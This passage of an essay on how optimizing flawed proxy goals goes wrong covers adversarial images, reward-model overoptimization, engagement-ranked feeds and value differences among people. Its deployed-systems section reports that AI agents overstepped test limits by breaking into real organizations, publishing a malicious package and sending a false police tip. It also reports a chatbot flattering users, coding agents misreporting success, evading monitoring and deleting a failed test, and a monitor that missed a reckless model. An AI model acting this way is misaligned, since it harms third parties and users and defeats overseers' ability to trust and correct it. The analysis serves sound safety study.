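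The second network had learned 1,000 categories from 1.3 million photographs. The search often failed when it changed each pixel separately. The network's median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although its confidence passed 99% for 45 categories. A search that built images from symmetrical and repeating patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. People would not have recognized most of these images either, though many had a feature typical of the category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

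This search could have produced recognizable pictures. On a website where people chose which images survived, the same pattern-building method had produced pictures that both people and the network could identify. But when the network's score decided which images survived, recognizable pictures had no advantage over meaningless ones. Many of the winning images repeated one element, such as the buttons of a remote control, and removing some of the copies often lowered the score slightly.

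Nguyen and colleagues think this happened because the network had learned only what separates each category from the others. Red stitching on white is a good sign of a baseball among real photographs, but the training data did not cover the vast number of images that look nothing like photographs. The test is a little unfair to the optimists, since nobody designed a classifier's confidence to measure how good a cat is. But a goal learned from people's judgements of ordinary cases also lacks data on cases that are far from ordinary.

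They also tried to correct the networks by adding the fooling images to the training data under a new label. For digits this did not help, and the search still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. For photographs, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. Part of that improvement came from learning to spot the generator's style, since the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the website into the new category. When they averaged three different networks, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

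A more direct search gives similar results. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about what image networks respond to, describes starting from random noise and adjusting every pixel to increase the response of one part of a network. It reports that this produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns. A long enough search also brings out some of what that part of the network detects, but the noise dominates. To get recognizable pictures, researchers have to constrain the search. They can penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, require that the image still score well after a small shift or rotation, or search only among images that a second model can generate. The last method gives the most realistic pictures, but it is unclear how much of the realism comes from the second model.

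Changing how the network is trained can also help. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a network to give the right answer even after the most damaging small change to each image. When they then maximized its score for a category, they got realistic pictures of that category. This network classified only 45% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with about 57% for the one that Nguyen and colleagues fooled. Optimization therefore worked much better on the less accurate network, which suggests that accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to what a strong search will find.

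Santurkar and colleagues limited their search, however, by starting from a blurry image with the same overall statistics as real photographs of the category and staying within a set distance of it. Their pictures also beat those of the best image generator of the time, 259 to 233, on a standard measure that depends on another classifier's confidence. They did worse on a measure of resemblance to real photographs, scoring 36 against the generator's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to their samples being essentially adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to get a particular response from one network and often work on others too.

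A later paper, *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025), changed the search but not the networks. It used CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a caption. Optimizing the pixels directly produced noise, as before. Fort and Whitaker then built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and optimized all the layers together while adding random shifts and noise. After 100 steps, the same models produced coherent pictures of erupting volcanoes and of Cambridge on a winter night. But words from the caption also tended to appear in the pictures, and they had to add a penalty for text to prevent this.

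For a single CLIP caption, both good pictures and meaningless noise score highly, and the search method determines which the search produces. This is more encouraging than the 2014 results because it suggests that the network has learned a good deal about what volcanoes look like, but a less constrained search can still find the noise. Fort and Whitaker note that large models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples and that no solution has worked at scale.

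Grace is right that a model that learns faces from data rarely leaves out the nose. But the quality of typical samples is weak evidence of the quality of the top-scoring image, so the argument from faces supports optimism mainly about systems that imitate what people would do or search only a little beyond it.

### True quality as the search gets stronger

The image experiments compare the two ends of a scale. To see what happens in between, researchers need a measure of true quality at every level of search, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treating its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written prompts, with the higher-scoring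 answer in each pair marked as better. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons.

They optimized a language model against each proxy using best-of-*n* sampling, which selects the answer with the highest proxy score from *n* answers, and using reinforcement learning. Throughout, they recorded the gold score, which neither method could use. They measured optimization strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, in nats. For best-of-*n* this is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers is about 5.9 nats and choosing the best of 60,000, the most they tried, is about 10.

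True quality rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$
R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)
$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the damage builds up. The values of α and β differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

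Quality peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at *d* = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). The table shows what the two formulas imply about overshooting.

| Distance *d*, relative to the peak | Divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-*n* | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
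|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

For best-of-*n*, the lower rows are very hard to reach. Suppose quality peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Losing a quarter of the gain then takes about 22,000 answers, and losing all of it takes about 24 million. Within any range that developers could practically sample, such a model's true quality declines mildly.

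Reinforcement learning has no such brake. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the formula holds that far, training for twice the ideal time leaves about 61% of the maximum gain, and training for three times the ideal time leaves the model worse than when it started. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so the same number of nats does not mean the same amount of optimization in both. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

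They also tested the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training with the penalty settled closer to the starting model, but true quality at any given distance was no better than without it. In their setup, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mostly because optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data, so the reward model learns to reward length, and the optimized model keeps adding words after they stop helping. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline.

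This kind of decline can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and measures true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fits about equally well. The two curves differ greatly far beyond the peak, so it remains unclear from these data how bad extreme optimization would be. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

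For one test question, Gao and colleagues asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy rated "A sponge" the best of 10 answers. From 1,000 answers it picked a tornado, which the gold model scored well below the sponge. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge's 0.48.

Most people would prefer the sponge, but the experiment counts the pothole as an improvement because its "true goal" is itself a model that makes errors. A real developer has to deal with a proxy that can differ from what judges choose, and with judges who can choose something other than what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Their curves leave out this kind of error by the judges, so results could start getting worse, measured by what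 people want, earlier than the formulas suggest.

### Better reward models and fresh feedback

Larger reward models delayed the peak and raised it. With the language model and the amount of data fixed, α and β changed smoothly as the reward models grew. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could treat α as constant, so only β fell. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak because β appears in an exponent in the formula for it. For example, if α were 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from about 7.4 nats to about 20 and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

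More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to measure true quality, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and then used to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true quality each proxy reached, at any level of selection, rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of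 the variation, compared with 57% for growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

They also derived a ceiling on the improvement. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has *M* comparisons and a divergence budget of *K* nats. Then, whatever the method of training,

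$$
\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}
$$

Here *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt, a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. Once *K* exceeds the second term in the braces, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling, because the data contain no more information about which answers are best. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting *K* grow in line with ln(*pM*). Under that rule, increasing *K* from 4 nats to 8 raises the ceiling from 2.8 standard deviations to 4 but requires about 55 times as many comparisons.

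The ceiling does not imply that quality falls once the data run out. The proof that developers can get close to the ceiling uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer by its expected true quality given the comparisons. This proxy's expected score equals expected quality however the answers are chosen, so harder optimization can stop helping but can't do harm on average. A decline therefore means that the reward model is overconfident about some answers, as well as lacking information. Better training might turn the decline into a plateau without more data.

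Real preferences are noisy, so Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with random errors in the comparisons, which changed about a third of the labels. The pattern was the same but slightly less tidy. They also got much the same result when they replaced best-of-*n* with the Boltzmann form, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty. But they applied this form to the 8,192 answers they already had, without training a language model. They leave tests with training and with human judges to future work. These results are evidence that today's reward models have the same problem when used to choose among many samples, and weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where Gao and colleagues' formulas allow much larger losses.

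Developers can also keep collecting feedback. In the discussion of Grace's earlier essay, one participant thought that freezing an AI's learned values and then making it much more capable could well go badly, but expected a real system to go on learning. Gao and colleagues calculated what this could be worth. Suppose a developer trains a new reward model after each of *k* equal stages, each covering a distance of *d*/*k*, and that each new model is as reliable near its own starting point as the first one was. The total gain is then

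$$
k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)
$$

The last term is the benefit of the fresh feedback. The formula also implies that ten stages would move the turning point ten times as far out and make the peak ten times as high. Those figures are only illustrative, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short, though they did not test this. Still, the formula shows why a curve for a frozen reward model poorly predicts the behavior of a system that people keep correcting, provided that they correct it before the damage occurs.

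### More capable agents with the same flawed goal

In all these measurements, researchers increased the optimization directly. A more capable system might also exploit a flawed goal more thoroughly. Gao and colleagues tested this with only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found no sign of it. The larger model started out better and gained less from training, but its true quality peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

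Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that capability often did matter. They designed nine flawed goals and trained agents from scratch to pursue them in four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for diabetes and an Atari game. Some goals gave the wrong weight to something people care about, some measured the wrong quantity and some covered only part of the situation. The researchers then made the agents' networks up to 10,000 times larger. In five of the nine cases, larger networks performed worse on the true goal, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

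One of the sudden drops came in a simulation of cars joining a highway. People want short journeys, but every agent's goal was a high average speed. Smaller networks slowed the traffic a little and let the car they controlled join. Only the larger ones stopped that car on the ramp, which kept the average higher. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it joins, all 20 travel at 50 miles an hour. If it stays on the ramp, the others travel at 60 and the average, counting the stopped car, is 57, but the waiting driver never completes the journey.

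This might explain why Gao and colleagues saw no effect of size. Both of their language models could already produce a wide range of answers, so either could find answers that the proxy overrated. A very small network in the traffic experiment may be unable to represent the strategy of waiting on the ramp. If so, capability matters most where less capable models were too limited to expose an error in the proxy, which would also explain why the drop was sudden.

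Two of the five failures are debatable because they depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true goal. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse only because the true goal also counted the political damage from acting before the public could see a problem. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who wants to minimize the total cost of insulin and expected emergency visits, though many patients would call it a success.

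The other four flawed goals did no harm as the networks grew. In one version of the Atari game, the flawed goal was to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored higher on both goals. Capability helps whenever the best way to satisfy the flawed goal is also a good way to satisfy the real one. In another version, the flawed goal gave too little weight to smooth flying. Both scores rose together early in training, but training for longer did harm, even though using larger networks did not.

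A quick check of the goals would have missed most of the failures, because the flawed goal and the true one were positively correlated in nearly all the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, even in the behaviour of fully trained agents. Results from smaller networks would not have given much warning of a sudden drop either. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they report did well on some tasks but performed close to or worse than chance on at least one.

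### What the systems were able to change

These experiments vary search strength much more than reach, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. Best-of-*n* sampling can only return an answer the language model might have given anyway. The image searches can change only pixels, and the traffic agent can only speed up or slow down the few cars it controls. A stronger search finds a worse option within those limits but does not expand them.

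Pan and colleagues came closest to varying an agent's reach when they let the traffic agent adjust its acceleration in finer steps. Its score on the flawed goal stayed roughly the same, but the true result got worse. More freedom to act therefore did harm even without raising the score, as one would expect if the flawed goal doesn't specify how to use that freedom. But a single experiment on acceleration control is weak evidence about systems that can spend money or recruit help.

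The experiments also cannot show how much of what people value a wrong goal would destroy. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores so that the starting model averages zero and one unit is a standard deviation. An answer that scores −1 is noticeably worse than the starting model's average, but no point on the scale marks an answer as worthless. When a curve falls back to zero, the model has lost only what optimization had added.

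Gao and colleagues considered the language models in their study too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can. In their experiments, the worst result of optimizing too hard was a bad answer, such as the claim that a tornado is full of holes but still holds water. A person who reads that can ignore it and ask again.

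## Deployed AI systems with slightly wrong goals

People can complain about AI systems in everyday use, retrain them or switch them off. The errors these systems make are therefore evidence about how well outside correction works, and curves from laboratory experiments cannot provide that evidence.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

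OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for such things as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

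An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The model switches from the honest answer to the flattering one when the weight on feedback passes one third, although the goal still includes both signals. Cross and colleagues studied this kind of error in their restaurant example, where the proxy included everything but weighted it wrongly.

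OpenAI could have caught the problem before the release. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the deployment tests tracked flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check because, much like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers, so it was likely to miss the same errors.

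OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this fast because it controlled which version everyone used, still had an older one that worked, and lost little by going back.

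OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. That figure measures exposure, and neither of OpenAI's two accounts estimates how many people acted on bad advice. The rollback ended the flattery but could not help anyone who had already made an impulsive decision that weekend.

### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Social media companies commonly choose which posts to show by predicting engagement, meaning actions such as replying, sharing or lingering on a post. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten of these actions. Engagement is a flawed proxy for what people want to see, because people also reply to posts that make them angry.

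Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this error in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated each tweet without knowing which feed it came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

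The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers with a lower opinion of the other side.

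Users rated the political tweets the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its choices as a whole 0.06 standard deviations higher. By their own account, then, the proxy did a little good overall and some harm in politics. That result is far from worthless, but the algorithm could only choose among posts people had written for other people, rather than create the most engaging post possible.

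People can also disagree about what the true goal should be. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This feed contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Someone who thinks people should hear from their opponents might count the loss of opponents' tweets as a new error. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a real feed with a larger supply might do better.

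The lasting damage is also uncertain. Milli and colleagues studied a single point in time, and they cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between parties over up to three months. Those experiments could not detect slower effects, such as people learning to write angrier posts because the algorithm spreads them.

A later study suggests that the problem has persisted. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter), scored their values on a standard list of 19, and compared those values with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The news site 404 Media quotes the study as finding that posts from accounts people had chosen to follow did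 reflect their values. The earlier and later studies measured different things, so comparing them cannot show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

Researchers had worried about this error for years. It persists because the people who can fix it have reasons not to. Twitter found in internal experiments that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform, and a company that sells advertising earns more when they do. Switching to a better measure of what users value could make its figures worse. The company also gets engagement data free with every click, but has to ask people what they value. The harm falls on users and public debate, and is too small in any one session for most people to notice.

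Users can partly correct the error themselves. Twitter let them switch to the chronological feed, and the Stanford researchers built a browser extension that reorders posts according to a user's stated values. But each option changes only one person's feed, and writers still have the same incentive to provoke. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days partly because it was the company getting the bad publicity and it had the power to act. The people harmed by engagement ranking do not control the algorithm.

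### Claude models that acted outside their tests

The remaining errors come from agents, which can act as well as write text or sort posts. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In each test, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did.

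When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, it attacked a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. It needed an email address to register, and to get the address it tried to obtain money for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

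It is unclear whether these were errors in the models' goals. Anthropic first attributed them to the models mistaking real systems for simulated ones, which would be an error of belief. Even a system with perfect values can do harm if it is badly misinformed. But Anthropic revised this view in September after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task.

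That looks like a goal that gives too much weight to the task and too little to what happens to other people. The error is still small in one sense, because the models kept to their assigned exercises. Anthropic found no sign that they hid what they had done, coordinated with other agents or pursued aims of their own.

The affected organizations had not noticed the first three break-ins, the earliest of which was in April. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI announced on July 21 that some of its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic started its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. The review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth break-in, from January.

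PyPI's automatic defences removed the malicious package after about an hour, which was too late for the 15 systems. No one at Anthropic knew at the time that the package was there. This was still the fastest correction in any of these cases, and it came from an institution that expects attacks.

A much weaker agent caused the best-known incident. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model sent through the tip form: "I recall seeing someone matching the description," although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model from submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

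The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. This also helped hide the error, since an investigator who followed up the tip might have exposed it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28. The police learned of it from the company on October 7 and called the delay "unacceptable".

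The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it ought to stop. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal tests and began changing Claude's training.

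### Noticing an error and stopping it

The dates show where the time went.

| Error | Time until the operator noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 3 days | New instructions the same night, and the old version back about 2 days later |
| Claude's break-ins from April | About 3 months | Tests stopped the day the review began |
| Claude's break-in in January | About 7 months | Public disclosure on September 9 |
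| The false police tip | 72 days | Police told after 9 more days, and the end of live internet access announced 2 days later |
| Engagement ranking | Known for years | A mismatch still present in a study published in 2026 |

Except for engagement ranking, the operators acted within days of noticing the problem. Nearly all the delay came before they noticed. OpenAI noticed quickly because millions of people were reading the flattery, whereas nobody was reading the logs of Claude's tests. Better monitoring could shorten this delay considerably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person.

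Stopping a system is easier than correcting its goal. When Anthropic recreated elements of the break-ins in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Retraining may have helped a good deal, but the error remains, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

Those percentages don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The released versions of Claude have safeguards that the tested ones lacked, and the simulation was designed to provoke the behaviour. Tests may also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied handled warnings and restrictions less well in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model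 that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially.

### Strong search with limited reach

Today's AI systems search some domains extremely well. In mathematics, they have proved famous conjectures that people had long failed to prove. Strong search does little harm there because the proxy matches the real goal so closely. When a computer can check a proof step by step, an argument that passes is almost always what the mathematician wanted. A proof also has no direct effect on anything outside mathematics.

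These deployed systems have much more limited reach. GPT-4o could affect the world mainly through what people did after reading its answers. Twitter's algorithm could reorder posts but not write them. The Claude models could act more directly, but in hours or days of work they compromised only a few organizations, mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. In every case, people could still withdraw or retrain the system.

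But a system searching for ways to complete a task can also find ways to extend its reach. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment by finding a previously unknown software flaw. Mythos 5 looked for money, a phone number and an email account because it needed them for its task, much as Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence would predict. These steps were small, and each model took them for the sake of one exercise, but they show that operators cannot assume a system's reach is limited to what they meant to allow.

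Greater reach can increase the total cost of an error and also change what the error does. The increase in cost is easy to calculate. An error that costs each user a dollar a day for 72 days costs $72,000 with a thousand users and $36 billion with 500 million. As for what the error does, a flattering chatbot that can only talk may encourage a bad investment, while one that manages the user's savings can make it. Restoring the old version would not bring the money back. Some systems would also be harder to withdraw than GPT-4o's update, given the dependence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

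For similar reasons, the absence of concealment is weak evidence. A system that can do little gains little by hiding its aims, so it may become less open if it gains more power. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is a small warning sign.

An optimist can reply that AI's reach will probably grow in stages, so people will meet each error before it does much harm. Anthropic now tests its models, for the first time, on misconfigured exercises like the ones that went wrong. This chance to correct errors is a real advantage over Yudkowsky's imagined minds, which get no second chance. But it helps only with errors that show up early. The error in the two-switch junction example would not, because crashes there stay rare until the search becomes strong.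 If safety depends on correction keeping ahead of AI's influence, the months it took to find Claude's errors matter more than the days it took to respond.

### Errors missing from the record

This section includes only errors that somebody found. If half of all errors were found within a week and the other half never were, every recorded case would look like a quick correction. The recorded cases therefore probably make correction look faster than it is, by an unknown amount.

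Deliberate searches give some idea of what goes unnoticed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in a similar share it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. A user who trusted that summary would have had no reason to look further.

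Anthropic also searched much more widely for break-ins, across 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that Anthropic's tests had not produced many more break-ins of this kind. The search is weaker evidence about errors that leave no such trace, like a slight bias in advice.

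Monitors also miss some kinds of errors more than others. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

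## Differences in values among people as a comparison

Even a monitor that caught every error in an AI's goal would need a standard to judge the goal by, and people disagree about the standard. Two people who both want a good world may differ over how much freedom to trade for happiness, or how much animals matter, so each has slightly wrong values by the other's standard. If slight differences are enough to ruin a strongly optimized future, people have reason to fear each other's values as well as an AI's.

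### Human values as a region

Grace uses the differences among people as a reason for optimism. Her argument goes as follows:

1. People would probably still differ somewhat in their values however long they reflected on them.
2. Human values are therefore a region in the space of possible values, not a single point.
3. If an AI's values fall inside that region, a future it determines should be no worse for you, in expectation, than one that other people determine.
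4. Showing that nobody can align an AI perfectly is therefore not enough to predict disaster. What matters is whether developers can get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is.

She adds that even one person might reach different values depending on arbitrary details of how they reflected. A slightly misaligned AI could then have the same values that person would have reached by reflecting differently.

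She also thinks the AI's values may differ only slightly from human values. If people learn their values partly from examples, differences among people come from much the same process as an AI's errors, and developers could reduce those errors with more data. The exception is an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, since its real goal could be almost anything.

But the region has many dimensions, and people may vary a lot in some and hardly at all in others. They disagree about justice and pleasure, but nearly all want there to be someone to enjoy the future. An AI could agree with you about justice more closely than your neighbour does and still lack a value that you and your neighbour share. In Wentworth's picture of a ridge, people might be spread out along the top while the AI is one step to the side. Grace's argument covers such an AI only if the AI's errors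 resemble the differences among people.

The argument also leaves open how good a future under other people's values would be. Whether it would give you 70% or a millionth of what your own ideal future would, you can expect about the same from an AI inside the region. Grace grants that the loss could be huge if your own ideal future is vastly better than other people's and you would otherwise have had some small share of the future. She doubts that both conditions hold, and says that if they do, you should worry about more general problems than AI.

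### Carlsmith's reversal

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that the fragility argument also applies to differences in values among people. Nobody who argues for fragility from extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy at extreme scores, has said how small a difference in values must be for the argument not to apply. Carlsmith asks of the argument, "How many human hearts did it condemn along the way?" Some of his friends are content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with experience machines, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would have lost nearly all value.

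His clearest pair of similar theories is classical and negative utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while strict negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. If a hospital can relieve 10 units of suffering without reducing anyone's happiness, both count that as a gain of 10. But suppose someone could create a world with a billion units of happiness and one of suffering. The classical utilitarian scores it at 999,999,999 and, with unlimited power, would fill the universe with happiness. The negative utilitarian scores it at −1, which is worse than a world with nobody in it, and would use the same power to empty the universe.

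Two classical utilitarians might also disagree. If their ideas of the best possible pleasure differ slightly, each could fill the universe with something the other considers a poor imitation. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share track through the middle of the network, so it makes no difference which one you take there, but they end in towns on opposite sides of the map.

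AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), also written mainly by Grace, presents such divergence as a danger in its own right. A utilitarian and a Christian may work together against poverty today. With AI, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient producers of pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a radical loss, even though both AIs did exactly what their owners wanted.

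Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families. Two complete egoists could have identical psychologies and still be opposed, because each wants everything for themselves.

Carlsmith points out that somebody who fully accepted this reasoning would not trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values a little. He does not believe this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, but he wants to know which of the assumptions behind the conclusion is wrong.

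The two readings create a dilemma. If nearly the right values are good enough when another person holds them, they may be good enough in an AI, and the fragility thesis is too strong. If they are not good enough, another person with unlimited power would be disastrous too, and the danger comes as much from the power as from the AI. To escape the dilemma, someone has to find a feature that would protect people from each other's values but not from an AI's.

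### Possible ways out

People have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking, so perhaps they would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls that prediction a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

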